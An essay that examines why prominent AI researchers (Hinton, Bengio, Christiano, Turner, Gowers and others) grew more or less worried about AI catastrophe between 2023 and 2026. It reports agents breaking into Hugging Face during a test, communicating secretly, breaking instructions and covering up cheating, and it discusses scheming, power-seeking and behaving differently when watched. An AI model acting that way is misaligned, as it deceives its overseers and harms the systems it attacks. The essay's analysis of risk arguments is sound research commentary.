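Roger Grosse, an AI researcher and colleague of Hinton's at the University of Toronto, is a less well-documented case. In June 2023 he told the New Statesman that for most of his 17-year career progress had seemed so slow that "it hardly even made sense to talk about human-level AI". He now thought that no one could still dismiss the risks out of hand, and that people who dismissed them needed to give more precise arguments for why the systems were safe. His reason was that language models had improved in a very regular way as developers added data and computing power, and were approaching human-level reasoning. He thought their remaining weaknesses were a matter of degree.

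Grosse changed his timeline and also moved the burden of proof in the way Aaronson recommends. But he described his old view from memory and gave no probability for the new one. He also knew that Hinton was worried, since Hinton had emailed him in February 2023 to say that there was a good chance of ending humanity in the next 20 years. Hinton says their conversation encouraged him to leave Google.

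In a 2017 TED talk quoted in the same article, Bengio asked his audience to "set aside your fears" about AI, because people were still very far from building a machine that could master the world as well as a two-year-old. The other evidence of his earlier views comes mostly from his own memory.

Other researchers were just as surprised by the progress but did not report the same alarm. When Aaronson asked his readers whether they had foreseen it, Misha Belkin, a machine learning theorist, replied that the theory had suggested such progress should be impossible with any method in the foreseeable future. Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author on the standard textbook, had long considered some of Ray Kurzweil's predictions wildly optimistic. He was now leaning towards Kurzweil, whose past predictions had turned out better than Norvig's own. Ernie Davis, a computer scientist at New York University,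 had not seen the boom coming even in 2019, but he put the chance that AI would be the main cause of an apocalypse in the next 200 years at less than 1%.

Nathan Lambert, formerly a senior researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, made a similar partial move. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would take over the work of software engineers, Lambert did not at first take him seriously. By September 2026 AI was writing all his code. According to Reporter.gr's *Πόσο ρεαλιστικές είναι οι προβλέψεις για αφανισμό της ανθρωπότητας σε 10 χρόνια;*, a Greek summary of a Washington Post article, Lambert credited the AI safety movement with real foresight about technology, but said that being right about recent trends does not make its more speculative predictions true. He is right, but people with a good record on the first belief, that human-level AI is near, should at least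 be heard on the others.

### The mood before the summer of 2026

Concern did not rise steadily after 2023. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many users found it disappointing. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, among them Hinton, Bengio and Russell. Most said their timelines had lengthened slightly over the previous year, but they were no less committed to the cause. One researcher, Jeffrey Ladish, was relieved to have more time. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said AI would still be a huge issue if human-level systems were possible at any time in the next 30 years.

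These interviews make the alarm of 2026 more informative, because people who had recently lengthened their timelines were evidently willing to respond to evidence in either direction.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Hinton and Bengio both pointed to the attack afterwards. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, wrote that the attack and OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem about how fluids move, had raised the stakes. But the people who cited the attack most prominently had already worried about AI for years.

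### Amodei and Pachocki

In January, months before the Hugging Face attack, Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that we were "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". In September he called on the whole industry to slow down. Noahpinion, in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, quotes him as saying that he had become convinced of this "over the last few months", and reports that his two reasons were the attack and the prospect of AI that improves itself without human help.

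Amodei already thought AI was dangerous. According to Ghaffary (2026), in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, he has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. But he changed his mind about what to do. He had thought that investing in safety might be enough, and he now believed that developers also had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up.

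Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI was also alarmed in September, but there is even less reason to call him a former sceptic, because he had never dismissed the risk and did not present his warning as a change of mind. According to CBS News, he wrote that the time "calls for extreme caution" and that no one was prepared for machine intelligence to continue its rapid rise. His reason was that AI does not develop in the same order as human intelligence, so as it overtakes people at more things, it becomes harder to tell exactly how capable it is. If he is right, a company could build a dangerous system without realising it.

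The same applies to many of the others who spoke up that autumn. Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who put the risk above 10%, had said in a 2022 talk that an AI which believed it could kill us would probably do so. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people might lose control of a self-improving system. He did not say that he used to think otherwise. Alexander (2026) points out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that leaders of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies. This is a good reply to people who think the warnings are a sales technique, but it also means we can't count those leaders as newly concerned.

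### Paul Christiano

Christiano is the most interesting of the people who were already worried, because he has said how his estimates changed. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped invent the method of training chatbots by rewarding them for answers people prefer. He later ran safety work at the US government's main AI agency. His concern goes back at least to 2016, when he and Amodei wrote a paper on AI safety that Chivers calls influential (*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

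In 2023 Christiano thought there was probably time. Patel, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, gives his timelines for very powerful AI as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, and calls them relatively modest. In September 2026, a day after joining the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, Christiano wrote that there was now a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. His argument, as Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, and Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI* report it, runs as follows:

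1. AI may soon be able to do all the work of AI research. OpenAI had predicted that this could happen within 18 months, while Christiano thought it might take anywhere from several months to several years.
2. That could set off an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described. Within six months AI researchers might make more progress in algorithms than people had made in almost ten years, since the invention of the transformer, the design that language models use.
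3. Developers train agents by rewarding them, which could give the agents a reason to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they are doing. Recent incidents suggest that this is no longer just a theory.
4. Rapid progress would make such behaviour harder to correct and more damaging.
5. If people build superintelligence without better ways of aligning it, they will permanently lose control of it, and most people could die.

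The second step is the most ambitious, because ten years of progress in six months is about twenty times the usual pace. Christiano accepts that the evidence is uncertain. New ideas may become harder to find, and AI researchers would still have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

He went further in three public lectures in November, which *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and that if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip. He meant that AI systems would run the world as people do now, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He stressed that the number was only a personal judgement, because nobody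 has a model that can produce one.

Christiano's timeline had shortened sharply. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) quotes Patel's summary that, without a slowdown, Christiano saw a one in three chance that within a year there would be a superintelligence that could overthrow the government. Christiano's 2023 estimate of 15% by 2030 works out at roughly 2.5% a year. The two estimates may not be for exactly the same thing, but the difference is too large for wording to explain.

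Christiano changed his mind about when the danger would come, but he had long accepted the rest of the argument. By his own account, he went from seeing a hypothetical risk at some point in the future to seeing a severe one within 6 to 12 months. Zvi observes that, apart from the timing, Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016.

Christiano also said he took the Hugging Face attack so seriously because it followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, with two important steps missing. The agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome, and they did not aim to take complete control. He thinks the usual way of correcting such behaviour is unreliable, because models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

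Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose two writers say they have no special knowledge of AI, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. It accepts that they communicated in secret, broke their instructions and covered up their cheating. Christiano's argument does not require volition in any deep sense, since an agent that has learned to pursue a high score can do damage whether or not it wants anything. The writers have a better point when they ask critics to trace the path to a catastrophe. Everyone agrees that the agents stopped well short of a takeover, and one attack can't show whether more capable agents would take the two missing steps.

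### Jacob Tsimerman

Some people who had never worked on AI also became alarmed. In the summer of 2026 Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, and immediately announced that he was giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety. In September he said he was setting up the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that Tsimerman made the change because he did not see much future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed and was very worried that AI could kill everyone.

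We should be careful not to read too much into this. The first reason would have been enough to make a mathematician look for something else to do even if AI were safe. He was also worried before the Hugging Face attack, since he had already written a paper with Andrew Critch that classifies the ways AI might cause human extinction. Nothing recorded here shows that he had dismissed the risk before, so he is a sign that concern was spreading, not a former sceptic. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, who joined the institute's advisory panel, had until recently been more anxious about climate change than about AI.

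Tsimerman argues for involving mathematicians on the grounds that if their work reduces the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million, or 0.001 times the world's population. But nobody can measure a reduction that small, or be sure that the work would not make things slightly worse. Tsimerman acknowledges that an international treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more good, especially in the short term.

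### How did the reasons change?

In 2023 most of the reasons were about what models could do. Hinton was struck by a model that could explain jokes, Bengio by GPT-4's reasoning, and Grosse by how regularly the models improved. These observations suggested that human-level AI was near and that AI might surpass that level, but they were much weaker evidence about what goals such systems would have. For that, people still relied mainly on the argument about subgoals, which Russell had been making long before ChatGPT.

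By 2026 the worried researchers could also point to things AI agents had done that nobody wanted. These actions were evidence about the agents' goals, which little of the earlier evidence addressed. The researchers' other new reason for concern was that AI was speeding up AI research. This is partly an argument about timing, but faster research would also make a mistake harder to correct, because people would have less time to notice it.

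The imaginary person from the start thought human-level AI was 90% likely and gave each of the other three factual beliefs a 50% chance, for a total of about 11%. If the Hugging Face attack persuades them that unintended goals are 80% likely, the total rises to 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 18%. If the prospect of automated research then convinces them that AI is also 80% likely to go well beyond human abilities, the total rises to about 29%. They haven't changed their estimate of how well we could stop such a system, but they may have to, since a faster system leaves less time to respond.

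One of the two new reasons is better established than the other. The attack happened, and OpenAI has acknowledged it, but the agents were taking a hacking test, which makes hacking more likely than in ordinary use. Fully automated AI research would matter much more, but in 2026 it was still a forecast. Like Good's explosion, it could also level off if improvements became harder to find. Christiano thinks AI researchers could overcome this problem, and his short timeline depends on their doing so.

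## Who became less worried, and why?

Far fewer researchers are known to have become less worried, and it is hard to name one as eminent as Hinton or Bengio. Most documented cases are younger or less famous people, who usually explained their reasons on specialist online forums. The fullest record is Alex Turner's. He proved theorems about why AI systems might seek power, and later argued that several standard arguments for catastrophe were wrong. But by October 2026 he was warning that AI had a one in three chance of killing humanity within ten years.

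### Turner's theorems

As a doctoral student at Oregon State University, Turner tried to make precise the idea that some subgoals, such as staying switched on, help with almost any goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), he and his co-authors considered an agent that moves between situations, each with some reward, and always makes the best possible choice. They proved that in many such environments, most ways of assigning rewards lead the agent to keep its options open.

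For example, suppose an agent can either switch itself off or stay on and choose one of nine other situations. If we rank the ten outcomes at random, being switched off comes first in one case out of ten, so the agent does better by staying on in the other nine. With 999 other situations to choose from, it does better by staying on in 999 cases out of 1,000.

The mathematics is sound, but it rests on two assumptions that may not hold for real systems. Developers don't pick rewards at random, and a trained network may not act in the best way to obtain them. Turner took up the second problem in an online essay, *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner argued that a reward is a signal that the training software uses to adjust the network, so that actions like those that led to high reward become more likely. What the network ends up wanting, if anything, is a separate question.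 This was a reply to the common idea that a system trained with rewards would want reward, so a clever enough one would seize control of the source and reward itself forever.

The example of the coin-collecting agent that went to the wrong spot supports Turner's point, but it isn't very reassuring, because a system that doesn't pursue its reward may pursue something else that nobody chose.

More recent evidence, such as the Hugging Face attackers' apparent interest in their scores, suggests that some systems come to care about something like reward. Turner denied only that training with rewards automatically produces a reward-seeker, so this evidence doesn't refute him. But it makes his essay a weak reason to dismiss the possibility that a system will seek reward.

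### Is AI easy to control?

Nora Belrose, who studied the inner workings of language models at the non-profit EleutherAI, and Quintin Pope, who had worked with Turner on how rewards shape values, went further. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), they put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. They gave several reasons:

- **Access.** Developers can read and change every weight in a network, and training uses this access to push the whole network towards the behaviour they want. Nobody can do this to a human brain.
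- **Testing.** Developers can put the same system through thousands of situations, and it need not remember any of them.
- **The human example.** The brain's own reward system is crude, yet it gives most people some concern for others. Training a network is a more precise process, so it should work at least as well.
- **Early learning.** Language models pick up human moral judgements from text long before they are capable enough to be dangerous.

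Access to the weights is a real advantage, but someone can read a trillion numbers without understanding them. Turner made a similar point in an October 2026 speech, reported in NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years*. He said some people think they must understand AI because they built it, as engineers understand a bridge, "but we haven't built AI like that". He also warned that a system may behave differently when it detects that someone is watching, which would make even thousands of tests less informative.

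The human example is also less comforting than it looks. Most people care about others, but some don't, and people with a lot of power often abuse it. Even if a system learns early what people value, it may not share those values.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepted much of the essay's argument as it applied to systems that mainly learn to imitate human text, but he expected the dangerous systems to learn in other ways. His objection has become more important since 2023 because developers now train agents much more by rewarding them for completing tasks.

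Belrose and Pope's argument is strongest as a reply to people who think control is nearly impossible. It doesn't establish a risk as low as 1%, which would require confidence about methods that developers had not yet invented. It also doesn't show that everyone who builds a powerful system will try to control it.

### The counting argument

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Belrose and Pope attacked one of the main reasons for expecting a system to deceive its developers. The worry is about a scheming AI, which behaves well during training only because it wants to gain power later. Carlsmith and Hubinger had both discussed versions of the following argument:

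1. A system with almost any long-term goal could have a reason to scheme, whether it wanted to make paperclips or prove theorems.
2. Only a few goals are the ones its developers intended.
3. During training, a schemer and an honest system might behave equally well.
4. There are far more possible schemers, so training is more likely to produce one.

Belrose and Pope responded that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't work. Suppose a network has to answer yes or no to 30 questions, and its developers train it on 20 of them. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to answer the other ten, and only one is completely right. If we simply counted the possibilities, we would expect the network to get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts. Real networks often do far better, because training favours some solutions over others.

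Hubinger replied that they should have counted the programs that could produce the answers, giving more weight to simple ones. This favors programs that have learned a general rule, so the argument no longer predicts that networks will fail. Whether to expect scheming then depends on whether it is a simple solution too, which nobody knows.

Belrose and Pope were right that a raw count is very weak evidence for scheming. Their criticism removes one reason to expect scheming, but it doesn't provide a reason to expect honesty. People should become less worried if the count was their only reason to expect scheming, but those with other reasons might hardly change their minds.

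Belrose and Pope do not describe an earlier, more worried view in either of their two essays, so the essays are not evidence that they had changed their own minds. But they did influence Turner, who wrote *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (x-risk is short for existential risk) as a memo for a retreat after reading a draft of their essay on the counting argument. Turner (2024) argued that the counting argument gives essentially no evidence that the usual way of training chatbots, by imitating text and then learning from human feedback, will eventually become unsafe in itself. He also thought that early works such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* were based on a misunderstanding of how training with rewards works, and had sent researchers in the wrong direction.

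His own theorems, which also rely on counting goals, are open to a similar objection. They show that most possible rewards would favour staying switched on, but developers don't choose from all possible rewards, just as training doesn't select from all possible answers.

### Did Turner change his mind twice?

Turner certainly changed his mind about some arguments, but it is less clear that he ever thought the risk was small. When he left Google DeepMind in June 2026, he had worked there on alignment for more than two years, so he must have started around the time of the memo or earlier. He probably would not have taken that job if he had thought there was little to worry about.

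In his departure essay, *why i left google deepmind* (2026), Turner explains that he resigned because Google had agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon without binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He thought he would probably have stayed a few more months if Google had not signed the agreement. Some news coverage suggests a different reason; NDTV's *Jacob's Right* (2026) describes the essay as a warning about increasingly capable AI.

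In the essay's short passage on AI takeover, Turner repeats the subgoal argument: an AI that wanted to hurt people would hide this, because people would switch it off if they knew. He thinks one of the best ways to catch such a system is for trained people to read the private text in which it works through a problem. A secure military data centre would by default have nobody trained to do this, and would also give a rogue AI access to powerful people and infrastructure. This is consistent with the 2024 memo, in which he questioned how likely training was to produce such an AI.

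By September, Turner was speaking directly about extinction. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Turner wrote that Coxon was right and that "it was literally my day job to think about how to stop that". EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) reports that he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three in a Guardian essay on 14 September, without giving a timeframe in that passage. On 23 October he told the NDTV World Summit in New Delhi that there was a one in three chance of AI killing humanity within ten years. The reports only paraphrase that figure, but they quote him as saying "It depends on what we do next". He described the estimate as an intuitive judgement, not the result of a formal model.

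Turner's one-in-three estimates for an AI takeover and for extinction within ten years are hard to reconcile, because a takeover might come later than that and might not kill everyone. If the chance of a takeover is one in three, 80% of takeovers happen within ten years, and half of all takeovers kill everyone, then the chance of extinction within ten years is about 13%. For both estimates to be one in three, every takeover would have to happen within ten years and kill everyone. Either Turner became much more worried in under six weeks, or he was using the number loosely.

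He was alarmed partly because, he said, researchers don't know how to give an AI system priorities that it will reliably follow. A researcher at a leading AI company had told him that people there no longer checked AI-generated work themselves and had built another AI system to monitor the first. He also feared an intelligence explosion. In an interview for NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026), he pointed to agents that "hack into real businesses without being asked to".

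Some of these reasons concern events and training methods that came after the 2024 memo, so he could hold both views without contradiction. He may have become more worried because AI companies began building different systems, not because he decided the old arguments were right. But he doesn't say so in his departure essay or in the reported parts of his speech. By the standard used for the other scientists, his rejection of certain arguments is well documented, but his supposed return to alarm has no earlier estimate to compare against and no explanation of what changed.

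According to NDTV's Hindi report *हाथ से निकल रही है AI की ताकत!* (2026), he wants to slow only the largest training runs and would let an Indian start-up keep building an assistant for farmers.

### A smaller risk or a remedy?

Belrose and Pope thought the risk was small because methods already in use were likely to work. Bengio later became more optimistic for a different reason: he believes he has found a safer kind of AI system, though he still thinks the ones companies are building are dangerous. Hinton hopes that giving AI maternal instincts could be a remedy, but he does not claim that the danger has passed.

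The imaginary person from earlier estimated a total risk of about 29%. If Belrose and Pope persuade them that unintended goals are 10% likely rather than 80%, the total falls to about 4%. If the person instead learns of a remedy that lowers the chance that we couldn't stop such a system, from 50% to 10%, the total falls to about 6%.

These seem similarly reassuring, but the second depends on companies using the remedy. If there is only a 50% chance that they will, the chance of failure is 30%, halfway between 10% and 50%, and the total is still about 17%. So a person who believes in a remedy has good reason to keep campaigning, and may sound as alarmed as before.

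Others have become less worried for less definite reasons. The forum post *my ai vibes are shifting* says its writer's p(doom) fell from about 5% to 1% over a couple of years, though the writer spent only about half an hour on the post and still considers AI a very serious issue. One reason given is that the computers and energy needed for AI may be too expensive for growth to continue on trend, but this is mainly a reason to expect a delay. A commenter reasonably asked why the post's considerations added up to such a large fall.

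In March 2026 Richard Smith, who was writing a book about AI and human extinction, announced that he was more hopeful. In *(Somewhat) More Optimistic*, Smith (2026) recalls being so depressed three months earlier that he ranted about the end of days to strangers at his brother's birthday party. His mood had clearly improved, but that doesn't necessarily mean he had lowered his estimate of the risk.

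### Why is falling concern so hard to find?

People who become alarmed often have something to announce. They may resign, sign a letter or ask governments to act. People who stop worrying can carry on with their work, and journalists have little reason to call them.

Alarm about AI can attract a lot of attention, as the coverage in September 2026 shows. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic after Coxon's resignation. Days later, a post by Bilal Chughtai, a research engineer who had left Google DeepMind in July, led to an international news story. Cyprus Mail's *Former Google DeepMind researcher warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026) called him the latest researcher to give such a warning.

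Turner presented his criticisms of the case for worry at a retreat, on an online forum and on the forum's podcast, while his estimate of a one in three chance of extinction was reported around the world. This is partly because a prediction of extinction is easier to report than a dispute about training methods, and because the public was far more interested in AI by 2026.

If researchers who become less worried are less likely to say so publicly, this could badly mislead us about which way opinion is moving. Suppose 50 researchers become more worried and 50 become less worried. If half of the first group say so publicly but only a tenth of the second do, we will hear from 25 who became more worried and 5 who became less worried. Opinion will seem to be moving five to one towards alarm, even though equal numbers moved each way.

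However, this explanation works less well for famous scientists. If Hinton announced tomorrow that he had been wrong to worry, it would be front-page news, and companies that oppose regulation would gladly quote him. It is therefore probably true that few eminent scientists have stopped worrying, though some may have lowered their estimates of the risk a little without saying so.

Silence is also poor evidence that people have stopped worrying. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (March 2026) observes that the public had moved on to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. But the safety researchers and advocates interviewed after GPT-5's release had mostly stayed committed. Six months after the article appeared, people were talking about the end of the world again.

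## Were they moved by evidence, by arguments or by one another?

Turner rejected several arguments for catastrophe after reading an essay, rather than in response to a new model. Hinton and Bengio had known the main argument for years and changed their minds after trying new language models. Others have mentioned a colleague, a grandchild or the attack on Hugging Face.

The table lists only reasons that people themselves have given, including arguments they worked out on their own. An empty cell means the person did not mention a reason of that kind, though it may still have played a part. "Unexpected model behaviour" here means something a model did that its developers had not wanted.

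| Scientist | Capability surprise | Argument read or heard | Colleague's example | Unexpected model behaviour | Personal circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good, 1998 | – | His own, about international competition | – | – | – |
| Stuart Russell, by 2013 | – | His own, about what success would bring | – | – | – |
| Scott Aaronson, 2022 | GPT-3 and DALL-E 2 | – | Christiano's theoretical work; the topic had become respectable | – | – |
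| Geoffrey Hinton, 2023 | PaLM and ChatGPT explained jokes | His own, about digital and analogue computers | Grosse encouraged him to leave Google | Hugging Face attack (2026) | His age, as a reason for leaving Google |
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 seemed to reason | Russell's book; Hinton's talk | – | Hugging Face attack (2026) | His grandchild |
| Douglas Hofstadter, 2023 | Deep Blue, Go programs, translation, chatbots | – | An interview with Hinton | – | – |
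| Roger Grosse, 2023 | Regular improvement of language models | – | – | – | – |
| Alex Turner, 2024 (less worried) | – | Belrose and Pope's draft essay | – | – | – |
| Dario Amodei, 2026 | Prospect of AI that improves itself | – | – | Hugging Face attack | – |
| Paul Christiano, 2026 | Prospect of automated AI research | – | – | Hugging Face attack | – |
| Timothy Gowers, 2026 | – | Soares and Yudkowsky's book | Tsimerman's invitation | Hugging Face attack | His grandson, as a reason to avoid the subject |

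### New models and an old argument

All five people who changed their minds in 2022 or 2023 cited what the models could do. Hofstadter told Kim that he learned to program at 15, when the slightest typing error could ruin a program, and came to see AI as the remote goal of making very rigid systems behave as if they were fluid. So as programs learned to translate, answer difficult questions and even write poetry, he felt some of his core beliefs about the world were collapsing.

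The timing also suggests that improvements in the models mattered. Aaronson recorded a podcast with Yudkowsky in 2009, Hinton talked to Bostrom in 2015, and Bengio read Russell's book in draft, but none of them treated the problem as urgent until the models improved. The argument had hardly changed in the meantime, so it can't explain the timing by itself. Yudkowsky agrees, although he could have credited his own years of advocacy. He told the One Decision podcast that AI professors had changed their minds because they hadn't expected AI to get as far as it did, and admitted that he hadn't either.

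However, being able to explain a joke doesn't make a machine dangerous. Norvig and Davis were also surprised by the progress, but Davis still thought an AI apocalypse very unlikely. Surprise leads to alarm only if a person already believes that a very capable system could be dangerous.

Suppose two people both raise their estimate that someone will build superintelligence this century from 10% to 60%. One thinks it would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other thinks 2%. The first person's overall estimate of the risk rises from 5% to 30%, while the second's rises from 0.2% to 1.2%. Both estimates rise sixfold, but only the first person is likely to consider changing careers.

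The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* applies a similar idea to the public. Most people are less frightened than Yudkowsky because they don't really believe anyone can or will build superintelligence, not because they are convinced it would go well. They could become alarmed by seeing AI improve, without learning anything new about why it might be dangerous. This is roughly what happened to Bengio, who already knew Russell's argument.

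Arguments can also change minds without new models, as they did for Good, Russell and Turner. Turner discussed his views in an interview with Shapira, *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, which has a chapter called "Meeting Quintin Pope & Rethinking AI Doom". He thought that technical work on alignment was going better than expected. But he still put the risk at 25%, which shows that a person can reject several arguments for catastrophe and still think the risk is very high. That autumn he reported one in three, but he described that figure as intuitive, so the small increase means very little.

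### Timothy Gowers

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has given an unusually detailed account of how he came to take the argument seriously, including the parts that don't flatter him. It begins in November 2024, when Yudkowsky said on Twitter that he wanted to record a long conversation with a well-known scientist who would press him on why credible people like Hinton seemed to believe that everyone might be about to die.

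Yudkowsky had already had such a conversation with Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, but it left him unsatisfied. It lasted four hours, and according to New Savanna's *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), much of it was tangential and the two men did not really connect until the fourth hour.

Somebody suggested Gowers, and in January 2025 he and Yudkowsky recorded a three-hour conversation hosted by Liv Boeree, a former poker champion. The recording was never released. Gowers had some problems with his sound, but he thinks the main reason was that he took the risk much less seriously than Yudkowsky and had little to offer except "level-1 arguments".

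Level-1 objections are the ones that occur to people when they first think about a subject. Level 2 consists of the standard replies, level 3 of the replies to those, and so on. Gowers's main objection was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us, and he doubted that it would have any. A level-2 reply is that a chess program will take your queen whether or not it wants anything. A level-3 response is that a chess program never tries to stop you from closing it. Someone who knows only the first level may think they have refuted the case for worry when they know little of it. Gowers admits he did this himself, and says he finds it disheartening when climate change deniers do the same.

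He had also been avoiding the subject. He wondered how he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years and didn't make a big effort to prevent it. He compares this to his attitude to the philosopher Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation*. Someone had told him that nobody could read it and not become a vegetarian, so he never read it and carried on eating meat.

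Three things changed this in the second half of 2026:

1. Tsimerman asked him to join the scientific advisory panel of his new institute. Gowers accepted because he didn't know how worried he ought to be, and decided that he should now think harder about it.
2. He learned more about the Hugging Face attack. When he started writing about the risk, he had been "too lazy" to read anything detailed about it and didn't know about its more disturbing aspects.
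3. At a conference dinner, Jessica Wang, another mathematician who had turned to AI safety, gave him a copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Nate Soares and Yudkowsky. He had resisted this book for the same reason as Singer's. He read it within 24 hours and found it better than he had expected.

Gowers says he is far too uncertain to try to persuade anyone of a particular view, and only hopes to nudge people towards taking the problem seriously. He doesn't say that any of this convinced him that catastrophe is likely. His colleagues got him to look at the arguments, which is different from accepting a conclusion because they held it. But they did influence what he read. He joined the panel of an organisation whose founder was already worried, then got the book from someone else who was.

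Gowers's grandson is about the age that Bengio's grandchild was in 2023. Bengio says that love for his family helped him face the danger, while Gowers says that thinking of his grandson made him want to look away. We can't predict from a person's love for a child which way they will respond.

### Has a debate persuaded anyone?

Nobody in the table credits a public debate with changing their mind. Aaronson's podcast with Yudkowsky didn't persuade him in 2009, and Gowers didn't begin to think seriously about the risk until more than a year after his recording. In his 2023 essay, Bengio mentions public arguments mainly to warn people on both sides, himself included, against overconfidence. He later looked for people who could reassure him, but they didn't change his mind either.

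In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker, a prominent sceptic, to a public debate. Pinker replied in writing that such debates seem confrontational and don't help people find the truth. Alexander agreed in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, but said he had wanted the debate because he thought Pinker's public writing was dishonourable. Pinker had already argued with Aaronson about the nature of intelligence, and was still making much the same case.

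It isn't surprising that debates change so few minds, since a person on a stage has a position to defend and can't go away for a month to read. Bengio changed his mind over a winter and spring, and Turner and Gowers both credit things they read. But debates may still persuade some of the audience, who seldom write about it afterwards. Gowers may also have remembered more from his three hours with Yudkowsky than he realises, although he doesn't say they helped.

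### Who spoke first?

Hinton and Bengio announced their changes of mind so close together that one may seem to have followed the other. Hinton wrote to Grosse about the danger in February 2023. Bengio signed the letter calling for a pause, which came out in the last week of March, and said publicly on 5 April that he had changed his mind. Hinton didn't sign the letter. He left Google in May and later that month gave the talk that Bengio cites.

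So Bengio was the first to speak publicly. He and Hinton may have discussed it privately before then, but Bengio's essay doesn't mention this. He cites Hinton's talk for the argument about digital hardware, and anyone can check that argument without knowing who made it.

We could have learned little about Bengio's reasons from his signature alone. Leslie (2023) observed that week in *FLASHPOINTS #10* that about a thousand experts had signed the letter, and that it was somewhat vague because they didn't all agree on what the risks were.

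Hofstadter mentioned Hinton only near the end of his podcast interview, after describing his own fears. He had seen an interview in which Hinton said part of him regretted his life's work and AI might be as important as the wheel. This may have made Hofstadter gloomier, but nine years earlier he had already told Google's engineers that he was terrified.

Colleagues most clearly influenced whether people acted or spoke. Hinton says talking to Grosse encouraged him to leave Google, and Aaronson admits he waited until AI safety was respectable. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes how Coxon's resignation prompted others at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI to warn of the danger. But Coxon had written that executives and senior researchers who chose sensible-sounding words for the press expressed fear when he heard them talk. If he was right, his resignation mostly revealed what his colleagues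 already believed.

### How many witnesses are there?

When several eminent scientists become worried, how much evidence each one adds depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason.

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9. You also think an expert is three times as likely to become alarmed if the danger is real as if it isn't. One alarmed expert should raise your odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. Three experts who reach their views independently should raise them to 27 to 9, or 75%, because each multiplies the odds by three. If the second and third are only repeating the first, you should stay at 25%. If they did some checking of their own, so that each multiplies your odds by 1.5, you should end up at about 43%.

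Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter changed their minds partly independently of one another. They were reacting to the same few models, so if those models were less capable than they looked, all three could have made the same mistake. However, they had expected different obstacles. Hinton had thought that brains learned better than artificial networks, Bengio that reasoning would need new ingredients, and Hofstadter that deep thinking could not come from signals travelling in one direction. Each saw the models do something his own theory had made him doubt, so their agreement is better evidence than if all three had been impressed for the same reason.

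Testing ChatGPT mainly provides evidence about capability. Hinton and Bengio also rely on the argument about subgoals, which Russell had already made, to explain why a capable system might be dangerous. If that argument is flawed, they could both be wrong, however carefully they tested ChatGPT.

By 2026 there was more evidence about the goals of AI systems, but a lot of it came from one event, the Hugging Face attack. Hinton, Bengio, Amodei, Christiano, Gowers and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have all cited it. In *Import AI 471*, Clark (2026) wrote that his worry about humans losing a conflict against machines "just went up", and that the scariest part was how the agents communicated and acted selflessly. The different backgrounds of these six people may help us interpret the attack, but we can't tell from one attack how often agents behave like this.

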